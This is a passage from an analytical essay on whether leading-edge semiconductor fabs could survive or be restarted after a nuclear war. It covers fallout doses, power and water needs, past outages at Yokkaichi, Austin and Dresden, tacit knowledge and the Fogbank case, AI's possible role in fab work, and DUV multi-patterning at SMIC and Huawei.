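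Contamination would therefore probably add cost and testing without stopping production. Ziegler writes in *Trends in Electronic Reliability* that purified materials can control errors from alpha particles at extra cost. After a war, fabs would need much of the same purification equipment anyway to reach ordinary purity. A fab might lose some months tracing contamination to a supplier. It might also sell chips with more soft errors, which for most purposes would be better than no chips. This conclusion depends on working filters and water treatment, and on someone thinking to test for alpha emitters when errors appear.

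### Radiation dose to workers

Fallout would affect people sooner than materials. SCOPE's rule for the first six months after an explosion is that gamma radiation from fallout drops to a tenth whenever the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. The sievert measures radiation dose by its effect on the body. If the rate outdoors one hour after the explosion is one sievert an hour, it drops to a tenth of that after seven hours, a hundredth after two days, a thousandth after two weeks and a ten-thousandth after 14 weeks.

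Anyone who stayed outdoors from the first hour would receive about 3.6 sieverts in the first two weeks, which could be fatal. A fab at such a site would have to close while its staff sheltered or left, even if its machines and chemicals were unharmed.

After two weeks, the work would be fairly safe. Someone who stayed outdoors for the rest of the six months would receive another 700 millisieverts. A worker who spent 40 hours a week in a fab that blocks 98% of the radiation, and the rest of the time in a house that blocks 80%, would receive about 3 millisieverts at work and 110 at home. The usual limit for radiation workers averages 20 millisieverts a year, and a dose of 100 millisieverts raises the lifetime risk of dying from cancer by about half a percentage point. Housing the staff in a solid building, perhaps the fab's own offices, would reduce their dose more than any change to the clean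 room.

CDC found a similar pattern for fallout from nuclear tests, which exposed outdoor workers most and people who stayed mostly in heavily built structures least. After a war, the crews who repaired power lines and drove supplies to the fab would run more risk than its engineers. Hosing down roofs and roads and scraping off the top few centimetres of soil, where most caesium stays, could reduce the dose to both groups. Workers would then have to bury the soil and keep the contaminated water out of the fab's supply.

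Places far from the explosions would have a much smaller problem. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* puts the average American's total dose from radioactive material taken into the body after distant tests at about 0.4 millisieverts. That is less than two months of natural background radiation. Even several times that dose would be no reason to close a fab.

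## Electricity, water and clean air for fabs

Even if its staff can work safely, a fab needs a constant supply of electricity, very pure water and filtered air. An interruption of a few minutes can stop production for a month, and a nuclear war could cut off all three for much longer.

### What a leading-edge fab uses

According to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*, an EUV machine uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 1.2 megawatts on average. High NA machines need about 1.4 megawatts. EUV accounts for only about 11% of a fab's energy use, according to TechSpot's *EUV chip production will soon reach record levels of energy consumption*, so a fab with 20 standard EUV machines would use about 210 megawatts, as much as 180,000 American homes. TSMC consumes around 9% of Taiwan's electricity, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

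At a rough guess, a fab that ran only one EUV machine would need several tens of megawatts. Scaling down a larger fab in proportion gives about 11 megawatts, but that is too low because fans, pumps and chillers have to serve the whole building however few wafers it makes.

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water after many of the steps, because drinking water would leave salts, bacteria and particles on them. A commonly quoted but fairly old figure is 5,700 litres of ultrapure water for each 300-millimetre wafer. At that rate, a very large fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month would need about 19 million litres a day, and newer processes with more steps probably need more. The 23,000 wafers a year that one EUV machine could support would need only about 360,000 litres a day, which a few good wells could supply. Fabs also need somewhere to discharge the used water. Dresden's chip industry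 produces as much wastewater as 250,000 residents, according to a Sächsische Zeitung (2024) article.

The strictest class in the international cleanroom standard allows ten particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre of air, while city air contains billions. Modern fabs need roughly this level only inside the machines and the sealed boxes that carry wafers, so the room can be thousands of times dirtier. Fans still have to push the air in the cleanest areas through filters at least 300 times an hour, compared with fewer than ten air changes an hour in an office.

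After a stoppage, fans providing 300 air changes an hour could cut the number of floating particles to a thousandth in about 83 seconds, if fresh and old air mix evenly. Dust that has settled on surfaces or inside machines takes far longer to remove, because people have to find it and wipe it off.

### Why a brief dip stops a fab

The 0.07-second dip that cut a Toshiba-SanDisk fab's output for the quarter by a fifth lasted about four cycles of the mains current. Even a dip this short can make relays drop out and controllers reset, which stops the machine with a wafer inside. The lost processing time would hardly matter by itself, since an etching step can take a minute or more.

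The effect of an interruption on a wafer depends on the machine it is in. An etcher leaves a film partly removed, and engineers may not be able to tell how much is left. In a cleaning bath, the acid keeps dissolving the film until somebody lifts the wafers out. Wafers in a furnace stay hot for too long. When vacuum pumps slow down, gas can flow back into the chamber, carrying dust. Even wafers waiting between machines can spoil, because some freshly cleaned surfaces oxidise within hours. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs in Austin, Texas, says that even a split-second interruption to a basic utility leads to a full recheck of equipment and product.

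The chip industry has a voltage standard, SEMI F47, to prevent this. It requires machines to keep working if the voltage falls to 50% of normal for 0.2 seconds, 70% for half a second or 80% for one second. A compliant machine would keep working through a 0.07-second dip unless the voltage fell below half. Longer or deeper dips need an uninterruptible power supply, which draws on batteries or a spinning flywheel, usually for seconds or minutes. Diesel generators then take over, but in most fabs they supply only safety systems and other essential equipment.

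Fabs could buy more protection than this. Batteries can carry a fab through faults in a working grid, but not through the loss of the grid. Running the 210-megawatt fab for 13 minutes would take about 46 megawatt-hours of batteries, and many grid batteries are now much larger. Running it for four days would take about 20,000 megawatt-hours, or generators burning about 1.3 million litres of diesel a day, which is about 40 road tankers.

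### The outages of 2019 and 2021

On 15 June 2019, the power failed for 13 minutes in Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) and Western Digital jointly made flash memory. TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019) reports that all five fabs on the site stopped. Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about six exabytes (six billion gigabytes) of memory. Shilov's *Western Digital* (2019) puts this at about half of the company's supply for a quarter. One reader's comment that the power cut outlasted the site's backup supply is plausible but unconfirmed.

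The power cut reduced Toshiba Memory's operating income by 34.4 billion yen, or about $320 million, in the quarter that ended two weeks later. Toshiba Memory Holdings' *First Quarter of FY2019 (Three months ended June 30, 2019) Financial Results* (2019) says that most equipment was working again by mid-July, so recovery took more than 3,000 times as long as the outage itself. In its July results, Western Digital (2019) recorded a charge of $145 million and expected another $170–190 million. The further charges came to $68 million (Western Digital, 2020), so the total cost was about a third less than the company had expected.

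The Texas freeze of February 2021 lasted longer, but gave some fabs time to prepare. Austin's power company warned Samsung before cutting off its fab on 16 February, and Samsung told Fortune (2021) that it had protected its equipment and wafers. The power returned on 20 February. TrendForce expected the fab to need at least a week to return to full operation (EMSNow), but output was close to normal only in late March (KVUE, *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*). *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021) reports that the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300–400 billion won, or up to about $5,000 a wafer.

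In September 2021 a foil balloon drifted into a substation in Dresden and short-circuited it. The outage is a useful comparison because it affected several chipmakers at once.

| Site | Time without power | Warning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Memory, Yokkaichi, 2019 | 13 minutes | None | Most equipment after a month, nearly all after six and a half weeks |
| Samsung, Austin, 2021 | About four days | Yes | Near-normal output about five weeks after power returned |
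| NXP, Austin, 2021 | One to two weeks | A little | Only initial production after a month |
| Infineon, Dresden, 2021 | 20 minutes | None | Restart after more than a day |
| Bosch, Dresden, 2021 | 20 minutes | None | Restart within hours |

The length of a power cut evidently does not predict well how long production stops. Once the machines have stopped and the wafers in them are spoiled, another hour without power adds little to the stoppage, at least until the building gets cold or damp. The figures also measure different things, the time to the first restart for Dresden and the time to nearly full production for Yokkaichi and Samsung.

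None of these fabs used EUV machines. Samsung's mainly ran 14- and 11-nanometre processes. A leading-edge fab would probably take longer to recover, and after a war it might not have the toolmakers' engineers or spare parts.

### Orderly shutdown and months without power

NXP normally takes about a week to idle a fab for maintenance and another two weeks to restart it. Before the power goes off, workers can finish the steps in progress, put the wafers in sealed boxes, flush dangerous gases from the pipes and drain any water that might freeze. Ideally they leave some power on. Ed Latson, who heads a local manufacturers' association, told KVUE that fabs are not designed to be turned off completely and need "idle power" to protect machines and wafers and run safety systems.

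NXP had no such week in 2021, when it lost its electricity and almost all of its gas and water. It sent everyone home except about 20 people at each fab, who slept there on cots. Their first job was to keep the large tanks of chemicals and gases safe. They had backup generators for this and could make nitrogen on site. Water froze in the pipes and burst the copper coils of the air handlers. To replace the coils, workers cut holes in the roof and used a crane to lift out parts weighing about 450 kilograms each. They then had to test just under 1,000 machines in each fab, measuring the particles in every one.

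Months without power would do more damage, and how much can only be inferred from the way the systems work:

- *Vacuum.* Air slowly leaks into the chambers and leaves moisture on the walls. Pumping it out again can take days, and damp air could damage the mirrors of an EUV machine.
- *Cleanroom.* Without fans, the air pressure inside no longer keeps dust out. Humidity rises and falls with the weather, and mould may grow.
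- *Gas lines.* Gases such as hydrogen chloride hardly attack dry steel, but with moisture they form acid. The pipes then corrode and shed metal particles into every machine they supply.
- *Water.* Bacteria grow in still water and coat the pipes with slime. Workers would have to sterilise the whole system and replace many of the membranes and resins.
- *Hazardous gases.* Silane, which fabs use to deposit silicon, can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine is deadly in tiny amounts. Automatic valves should close when the power fails, but a small leak could build up while the detectors and exhaust fans are off.

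In a safety brochure, Infineon warns neighbours of its Dresden plant that a fire there could release toxic or corrosive gases (Infineon, 2025). Anyone entering an abandoned fab would need breathing equipment and help from someone who understood the gas system.

The amount of work is easier to estimate than the damage. If each of 1,000 machines took one team a week to restore, 50 teams would need 20 weeks and ten teams nearly two years. This assumes every machine can be repaired with the parts available, but some would have to supply parts for the rest.

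Managers of a fab that was cut off from supplies could see the chemical shortage coming and would probably have time for an orderly shutdown. An unstaffed fab would have nobody to carry one out, so equipment that had survived the war intact could be in poor condition a year later, especially in a cold or humid place.

### A fab with its own power plant

GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, comes close to running its Dresden fab independently of the grid. Gas engines at the site provide electricity, heat and cooling, so the outage caused by a stray balloon had only "some limited impact" there, according to a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Stray Balloon Triggers Chip-Making Outages at German Plants*. The engines did not cover all of the site's production, but the company said it would become completely independent of the public grid within five years.

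Global Energy Monitor's *EVC / GLOBALFOUNDRIES power station* gives the plant's capacity as 68 megawatts, about a third of what the fab with 20 EUV machines would need. GlobalFoundries planned new engines for its two energy centres and a third centre with eight more, according to GICON's environmental report, *UVP-Bericht für die Modernisierung der EVC 1 und EVC 2* (2022). Together they would burn up to 354 megawatts of natural gas and, at the 45% efficiency that good modern engines can reach, supply about 160 megawatts of electricity. In April 2022 the company applied to build the third centre. The decision, Landesdirektion Sachsen's *Vollzug des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes (BImSchG)* (2025), came three years later, leaving about 17 months of the five years.

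A fab could therefore run without a grid, and in one way this might be better, because faults elsewhere could no longer interrupt its power. But it would have no grid to fall back on if its own power plant failed, so it would need spare engines and a way to start them without outside power. The Dresden site has many engines, each using about 12 megawatts of fuel, so losing one is manageable.

Fuel supply is the weak point of on-site generation. At full load, the planned engines would burn about 800,000 cubic metres of gas a day. A month's supply in liquid form would fill a tank of about 40,000 cubic metres, around a quarter of the cargo of a large gas tanker. Few sites would have that much storage, so a fab that generates its own electricity usually depends on a gas pipeline. In Texas the gas supply failed along with the electricity, and NXP had to switch to diesel. A nearby hydroelectric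 dam would suit an isolated fab much better, since it needs no fuel and its reservoir could also supply water.

TSMC's energy-saving programme cut the peak power of its EUV machines by 44% but their yearly consumption by only about 8%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s EUV Program Cuts Peak Power 44%* (2025). The lower peak would matter more to an isolated fab, whose power plant has to be able to meet peak demand.

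### Soot and cold

The air near burning cities would be full of soot, but filters could probably remove enough of it. Suppose the outside air contains 100,000 soot particles per cubic centimetre, about as many as near a large fire. The intake filters let through one in 2,000, fresh air makes up 2% of the air that the fans circulate, and the final filters let through five in a million. The air reaching the machines would then contain about five particles per cubic metre, which is within even the strictest cleanroom limit. The same filters would stop most radioactive dust.

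Keeping the filters working would be harder. If smoke made the air 50 times as dusty as usual, an intake filter that normally lasts a year would clog in about a week. The filter also wouldn't stop gases from the fires, including ammonia, which spoils photoresist, so the fab would need plenty of charcoal or other chemical filters too. This problem should ease within weeks, as rain clears the lower air.

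Cold would do little harm to a running fab, because nearly all of its electricity ends up as heat. Cold weather could even save water. GICON says that some of the coolers planned in Dresden need to be sprayed with water only when it is at least 10°C outside. In a fab without power, cold could burst pipes, as it did at NXP. Draining the pipes beforehand would be one of the cheapest ways to preserve a fab until someone could run it again.

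### Local supplies and a working region

| Need | What the site could provide | What it would still need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Engines, or a nearby dam | Fuel for the engines, spare parts |
| Ultrapure water | A well or river and a treatment plant | Membranes, resins, lamps and chemicals |
| Clean air | Fans, and filters from stock | New filters and charcoal |
| Nitrogen | A plant that separates it from air | Spare parts |
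| Safety | A trained crew and generators | Diesel, food and replacement detectors |

Staff at a well-stocked fab could thus maintain it without outside help for some months, but major repairs would be harder. NXP brought in a 350-ton crane and new coils within weeks of the storm because most of the world outside Texas was working normally. An isolated fab might wait a year for the same parts, or have to make them.

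The government would also have to be willing to supply the fab while other users went without electricity. Samsung was the largest customer of Austin's power company, but during the February 2021 freeze in Texas it was one of the big industrial users asked to shut down. NXP, another chipmaker, was told that its electricity would go to the community, where outages were already widespread. After a nuclear war, a government would face this choice every day through a much longer winter.

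## Skilled workers and unwritten knowledge

A government can direct electricity to a fab, but the fab also needs people who know how to run it. If those people died without passing on their unwritten knowledge, survivors would have to work it out again, even if every machine were undamaged.

### What a manual leaves out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes tacit knowledge as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how, and parents don't teach it with a list of instructions.

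In a hypothetical fab, two etching machines of the same model run the same program, but one cuts slightly too deep at the edge of the wafer for a day after each cleaning. The engineer in charge knows this, so she runs some scrap wafers first and then shortens the etch by two seconds. The toolmaker's manual doesn't mention the problem because it is peculiar to this machine. A newcomer who followed the manual would spoil wafers and might need weeks to find out why.

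The engineer could easily write down the two seconds, but she would find it harder to describe how she can tell from a pump's sound that it will soon fail. Some conditions may also matter without anyone knowing it, such as a trace of moisture in a gas line that happens to help.

Intel deals with such unknowns through a method called Copy Exactly. When it moves a new process from its development plant to another fab, it copies the equipment, suppliers, plumbing, clean room and training methods, according to Intel (1998). China Daily (2006) reports that engineers also matched the colour of workers' gloves and the type of fluorescent lights. Employees from other sites spent more than a year in Oregon learning their small part of the process. In a talk at Stanford, STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalls telling a meeting of 21 people that they could vote on the idea, but that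 he had 22 votes. Many employees disliked the rule because they wanted to adjust the settings at their own fab.

When Intel transferred its early manufacturing processes, it was enough to check that the finished chips matched. McDonald explains in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that these processes had few variables, so engineers could easily trace an unexpected result to its cause. As processes became more complex, this check was no longer enough.

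Intel's engineers probably did not know exactly which details mattered, or they could have copied only those. Copying the gloves may have been easier than testing whether they mattered, but either way, a written description of the process could omit something essential. The method would also help survivors, because it puts people with the same skills in several places. Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*, from its annual report for 2020, says that the company still transferred new processes identically from one development fab. If a war destroyed that fab, staff elsewhere would still know how to run the existing process, though perhaps not how to develop the next one.

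After a war, no fab could copy an existing process exactly for long. It would have to accept chemicals from new suppliers and parts from a local workshop, and each change could disrupt another part of the process. In *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, a thesis that follows one proposed change through Intel's approval procedure, Fong notes that little had been written about maintaining a copied process. Survivors would face many changes at once, with fewer people to judge them.

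### Lee's vanished workforce

In the Asterisk debate on self-sufficient AI, Timothy B. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. He said that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a specific machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

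Lee offered no calculation and said he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. His scenario is close to the unstaffed case, but his survivors have an undamaged economy to help them, which would make rebuilding easier than after a nuclear war. He also imagined that all chip workers were gone, which would make it harder, since a war would probably spare at least some of them.

Nobody has tested whether chipmaking can be rebuilt from incomplete instructions, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where designers have had to work from such instructions.

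### Copying the bomb and remaking Fogbank

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 to design the first atomic bomb, physicists understood the basic idea well. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a chapter co-written with Spinardi, recounts how the physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller not to bother joining, because putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the increase came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but many practical tasks had also proved much harder than expected. For instance, staff had assumed they could get a suitable gun from the military for one type of bomb, but they ended up designing most of the gun themselves.

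In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists then needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to design the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

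Missing skills do not explain all of these delays. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so its four years are a poor guide to how long restarting an existing factory would take. MacKenzie and Spinardi also give reasons not to exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge. People who repeat a feat know from earlier efforts roughly how hard it is, they can borrow skills from related industries, and they may find a simpler way to do it. All three reasons apply to chips. In the unstaffed case, engineers from older fabs would already understand vacuum pumps, photoresist and yield, and would need to learn only what was different.

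Fogbank is a closer comparison because its makers were trying to repeat their own organisation's earlier work. It is a secret material in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s. Almost everyone who had worked on production had since retired or left, and the factory had been dismantled except for a small pilot plant.

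In 2000, the NNSA began planning to make Fogbank again. It thought two years would be enough to relearn the process, but the new factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule. These problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

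Scientists at Los Alamos eventually traced the fault to the absence of an impurity that the material needed. The old process had left the impurity in, but the modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so they could not have written it down or told their successors.

People disagree about how much the loss of experts was to blame. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces answers in which the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but accepted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. In a separate post, the Center argued that the auditors had found bad management rather than a lack of expertise. Much evidence supports this view. The NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 to spend the money elsewhere, and quarrelled with its contractor over safety rules. When it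 resumed the pilot work, it learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product.

The dates suggest that lost knowledge caused a smaller part of the delay than people often assume. The new factory opened in about spring 2006, and the NNSA said it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. Relearning the process at full scale therefore took about two years, as the NNSA had predicted. Most of the eight years since 2000 had gone into planning and construction.

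Still, that was two years for one material, with help from national laboratories. If a leading-edge fab had a hundred processes that each took two years to relearn, a hundred capable teams working in parallel could finish in two years, while ten teams would need 20. Lee's "decades" is therefore believable if very few suitable people are available, but probably too pessimistic if survivors can gather enough engineers from older fabs.

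### Whether AI could supply the missing skills

Ajeya Cotra replied to Lee that AI companies would already have trained systems to do the work of the vanished Taiwanese engineers, because automating it would be profitable. She also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the work quickly by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Some of the skill in Lee's example has already moved into software. Fabs have long used control programs that measure wafers after a step and adjust the machine for the next batch. Such a program might well make the two-second correction in the etching example. But it adjusts the machine only within set limits. When a measurement falls outside them, it stops the machine and an engineer has to find out what is wrong.

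Companies also use software to search for the causes of problems. Intel (2022) describes a system that lets managers look across a whole factory, find under-used machines and trace problems to their root causes, though any broken machines must still be repaired. Intel says that it built the analysis within 48 hours and that the analysis rapidly increased production at one factory. However, Intel is describing its own work and gives no measured comparison with what engineers would have achieved without the system.

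Researchers at Lam Research, an American toolmaker, published a better test in 2023. In a game, engineers and optimisation programs searched for the right settings for a simulated etching process, trying to spend as little as possible on experiments. Experienced engineers did better at the start, when the settings were far from right, but the programs were much cheaper near the end, when only fine adjustments remained. When experts started and a program finished, the search cost half as much as with experts alone.

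The programs in that game had no prior knowledge of etching, and later AI systems trained on textbooks might need less human help at the start. The result also suggests that a fab's old settings, if they survived, could replace the expert's first moves. They would put the process close to its target, where even simple programs do well. However, the game simulated only one step and did not include equipment failures.

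Cotra's argument about profit works best for faults that occur often. Suppose a certain fault occurs once in ten years on each machine of a given type. A fab with 20 of these machines would log only about 20 examples in a decade, while a toolmaker with 2,000 machines in the field would collect about 200 in a year. The toolmaker is much better placed to train an AI in repairs, so survivors would need a copy of that AI, not just one that had worked in their own fab. To protect their secrets, both companies would probably keep such systems on their own computers, where a war could destroy them. Suppliers further up the chain have less reason to automate, so there might be no AI trained in their work.

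Learning by trial and error in a fab is slow, even for clever people. Workers can measure the result of a single step within hours, but some mistakes show up only when workers test the finished chip, about eleven weeks after the wafer started. Suppose newcomers begin with five fatal defects per square centimetre and need to reach 0.1, the figure used earlier for a good process. This takes about 14 months if each eleven-week cycle halves the number of defects, and almost four years if each cycle removes only a fifth of those remaining.

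An AI that learned more from each batch could make the difference between those two figures. The fab could also process test wafers ahead of the others, which might halve the cycle time. But if the AI had to wait weeks for each result, thinking a thousand times faster than an engineer would help only a little. Trials would also use up photoresist and spare parts, and a cut-off fab might run out of both before it had learned enough.

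### TSMC's experience in Arizona

TSMC's first leading-edge fab in Arizona is an example of building a fab when experts can move and teach others. The company planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025, saying that too few workers had the skills to install equipment in such a fab and that it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local construction unions disputed this explanation and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. The fab started volume production in late 2024, so the delay was shorter than the company had expected.

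TSMC relied heavily on its Taiwanese staff to start its Arizona fab. It sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training that typically lasted a year or more, and in 2024 about half of the roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. That October, the head of TSMC's American business said the Arizona yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The figure is the company's own and covers a new fab's early output, and the process had already been in production in Taiwan for more than two years. It is still good evidence that a leading-edge process can work on another continent if enough of the people who know it move with it.

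The team in Arizona could also call TSMC's engineers in Taiwan when something went wrong. After a war, a surviving team might have nobody to ask. The Arizona result is therefore some evidence of what 1,000 experienced people can do, but almost no evidence of how survivors would manage without experienced people.

### A tenth of the experts, or none

Roughly 85,000 people may have the critical skills, but nobody keeps a count, and the true figure could easily be half or twice that. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. If a third of them have skills that matter for its newest processes, that is about 27,000 people. Samsung and Intel together might have about as many. ASML has around 10,000 people in customer support, and the other toolmakers could add a similar number. Another 10,000 might work on optics, masks, photoresist and other specialised supplies.

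Most of these workers live in a few places. The largest group is in the cities along Taiwan's west coast. Others are around the Samsung fabs south of Seoul, in Oregon and Arizona, in Japan, near Veldhoven in the Netherlands, and near the Zeiss works in southern Germany.

Some skills are much rarer than the size of the workforce suggests. Mackenzie and Spinardi found in the 1990s that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers, although its weapons laboratories employed thousands of people. The nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff they interviewed said repeatedly that the work still required human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. Chipmaking probably has similarly small groups of experts, such as the people who can work out why two steps that work separately fail together.

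If a tenth of the experts survived, about 8,500 people would be left, several times the number of experienced staff TSMC started its Arizona fab with. The main question is therefore whether they would have the right skills between them. Suppose a fab needs 300 specialities and each expert has an independent one-in-ten chance of surviving.

| People who have each speciality before the war | Chance that all of them die | Specialities lost, out of 300 |
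|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 177 |
| 20 | 12% | 36 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1 or 2 |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | Practically none |

Widely shared skills would almost certainly survive, while many rare ones would disappear. But if no experts survived, all 300 skills would be lost, no matter how many people once had them.

Colleagues would tend to survive or die together, which might be better for chip production than if survivors were scattered evenly. The complete staff of one fab in Arizona would have nearly all the skills needed to run it and would be used to working together. The same number of people spread across four continents might have more skills in total but no way to meet. A surviving fab team would still lack most of the skills of the people who make its machines and chemicals.

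If each expert trained two newcomers over 18 months, and everyone then did the same again, 100 experts would become 900 in three years, though the teachers would have less time to run the fab. Intel's year in Oregon suggests that 18 months is reasonable for learning one small part of a process. If there were no experts, the first newcomers would have to learn from machines and records, and nobody could tell them which of their ideas had already failed.

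Survivors could also lose unwritten knowledge by waiting too long to rebuild. MacKenzie and Spinardi write that skills decay without practice, and that tacit knowledge might vanish after a gap of about two generations. An engineer who was 45 at the time of the war would be 65 if new fabs took 20 years to build. A government that eventually wanted leading-edge chips would do well to keep some of these engineers working in a simpler fab, where they could train successors.

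### Recipes, logs and manuals

A fab keeps detailed records. Each machine has recipes that specify the gases, temperatures, pressures and times for every step. Computers store sensor readings from the machines, measurements of the wafers and the route each wafer took. The fab also keeps repair logs and instructions for what to do when a measurement goes out of range. Toolmakers have their own service manuals, drawings and diagnostic software.

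Good records can remain useful long after production ends. At the Rocky Flats Plant, which made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons before it closed, workers documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says this documentation still helps its staff make better decisions. However, Los Alamos has specialists who can interpret the files, and survivors in an unstaffed fab would have no such specialists. Even poor records can help. According to a Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the team that revived Fogbank reconstructed the process from historical records because most of the original staff were no longer available.

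Repair logs might be more valuable than the final recipes. A recipe gives the right temperature, but a log of past failures may show why engineers chose it, such as what goes wrong ten degrees higher. Survivors would need that information as soon as they had to use a different chemical or a worn part. However, the logs are also the least tidy records, full of abbreviations that only colleagues understand.

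Gaining access to a fab's records could be harder than understanding them. Fabs encrypt their secrets and protect them with passwords, and some toolmakers' service software works only for authorised technicians. If everyone with the passwords were dead, the data could be intact but useless. The records may be in Chinese, with manuals from Dutch, American and Japanese suppliers. An AI could translate them and search millions of log entries for past faults similar to a current one, which may be the most useful thing it could do for an unstaffed fab in the first months.

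If a fab had working machines and fresh supplies, a reasonable guess is that a tenth of the experts, working together with readable records, would need one to three years to make usable leading-edge chips. Engineers from older fabs who had the records but no leading-edge experts would more likely need five to ten years. With neither experts nor records, Lee's estimate of decades would be plausible. The longer estimates assume that people can keep the machines working while they learn, which is doubtful for EUV machines because they may need new parts within months.

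## Whether older chip processes would be enough

Survivors could make older kinds of processor that don't require EUV machines, and OpenAI has already trained capable AI on such processors. It trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre processor. It reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, which TSMC made on its first 7-nanometre process. That process needed only DUV machines, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

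However, the V100 and A100 were among the best products of an undamaged industry. Survivors might have the right lithography machines and still lack the yield, memory or electricity to make such processors useful.

### Printing fine lines with coarse light

Engineers measure fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Immersion machines, the best DUV type, can print a pitch as small as about 80 nanometres in one exposure. A 7-nanometre process needs a pitch of around 30 nanometres for its finest lines, so fabs use multi-patterning.

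The simplest method splits a layer between two masks. The fab prints and etches half of the lines, then prints the other half in the gaps. The second set must line up accurately with the first. If the final gaps should be 20 nanometres wide, a 4-nanometre error leaves 16 on one side of a line and 24 on the other.

Another method needs only one exposure to make four times as many lines. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes it for the fins of transistors:

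1. An immersion machine prints lines with a pitch of 90 nanometres, and an etcher copies them into a temporary layer.
2. A deposition machine covers these lines with a thin, even film of silicon dioxide.
3. A plasma etches straight down. It clears the film from flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. Another plasma removes the temporary lines. Two walls now stand for each original line, so the pitch is 45 nanometres.
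5. A second round of deposition and etching halves the pitch again, to 22.5 nanometres.
6. An etcher copies the result into the silicon.

The finished fins were 7 nanometres wide at the top. The method makes only regular rows of lines, some joined in loops, so the fab needs more masks to cut them where the circuit requires. Each extra step can ruin chips. If multi-patterning adds 100 steps and each ruins one chip in a thousand, about 10% of the chips are lost. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow* reports that splitting wires between masks can also make a chip slower.

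SemiWiki argues that multi-patterning with two DUV exposures is much cheaper than a single EUV exposure and uses half as much energy. But costs rise as fabs use DUV to make finer patterns. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites experts who doubt that going much beyond what China has already achieved would be economical, because of the higher costs, lower yields and larger chips. Survivors without EUV would have to accept these drawbacks and find the extra photoresist, gases and machine time.

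### What SMIC and Huawei have achieved

The Chinese foundry SMIC has taken multi-patterning furthest. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone chip that SMIC had made for Huawei on its N+3 process. They found 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning for the fins and the finest wires, and double patterning for the next two layers of wiring. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the process still falls well short of commercial 5-nanometre processes.

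Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more work on one watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. The gap comes partly from Apple's better designs and partly from its newer process.

Huawei's best AI processor in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI. Going by specifications, it is about seven times slower than Nvidia's newer B300, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach roughly 17 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar figures of five and 17 times. Both analyses rely on the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would be.

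Huawei's output is still enormous by the standards of a damaged world. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output but more than a hundred times the computing power that reportedly trained GPT-4. Daily Sabah's *Huawei unveils chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* describes Ascend processors as central to running Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4. Training models on these processors is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on them, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

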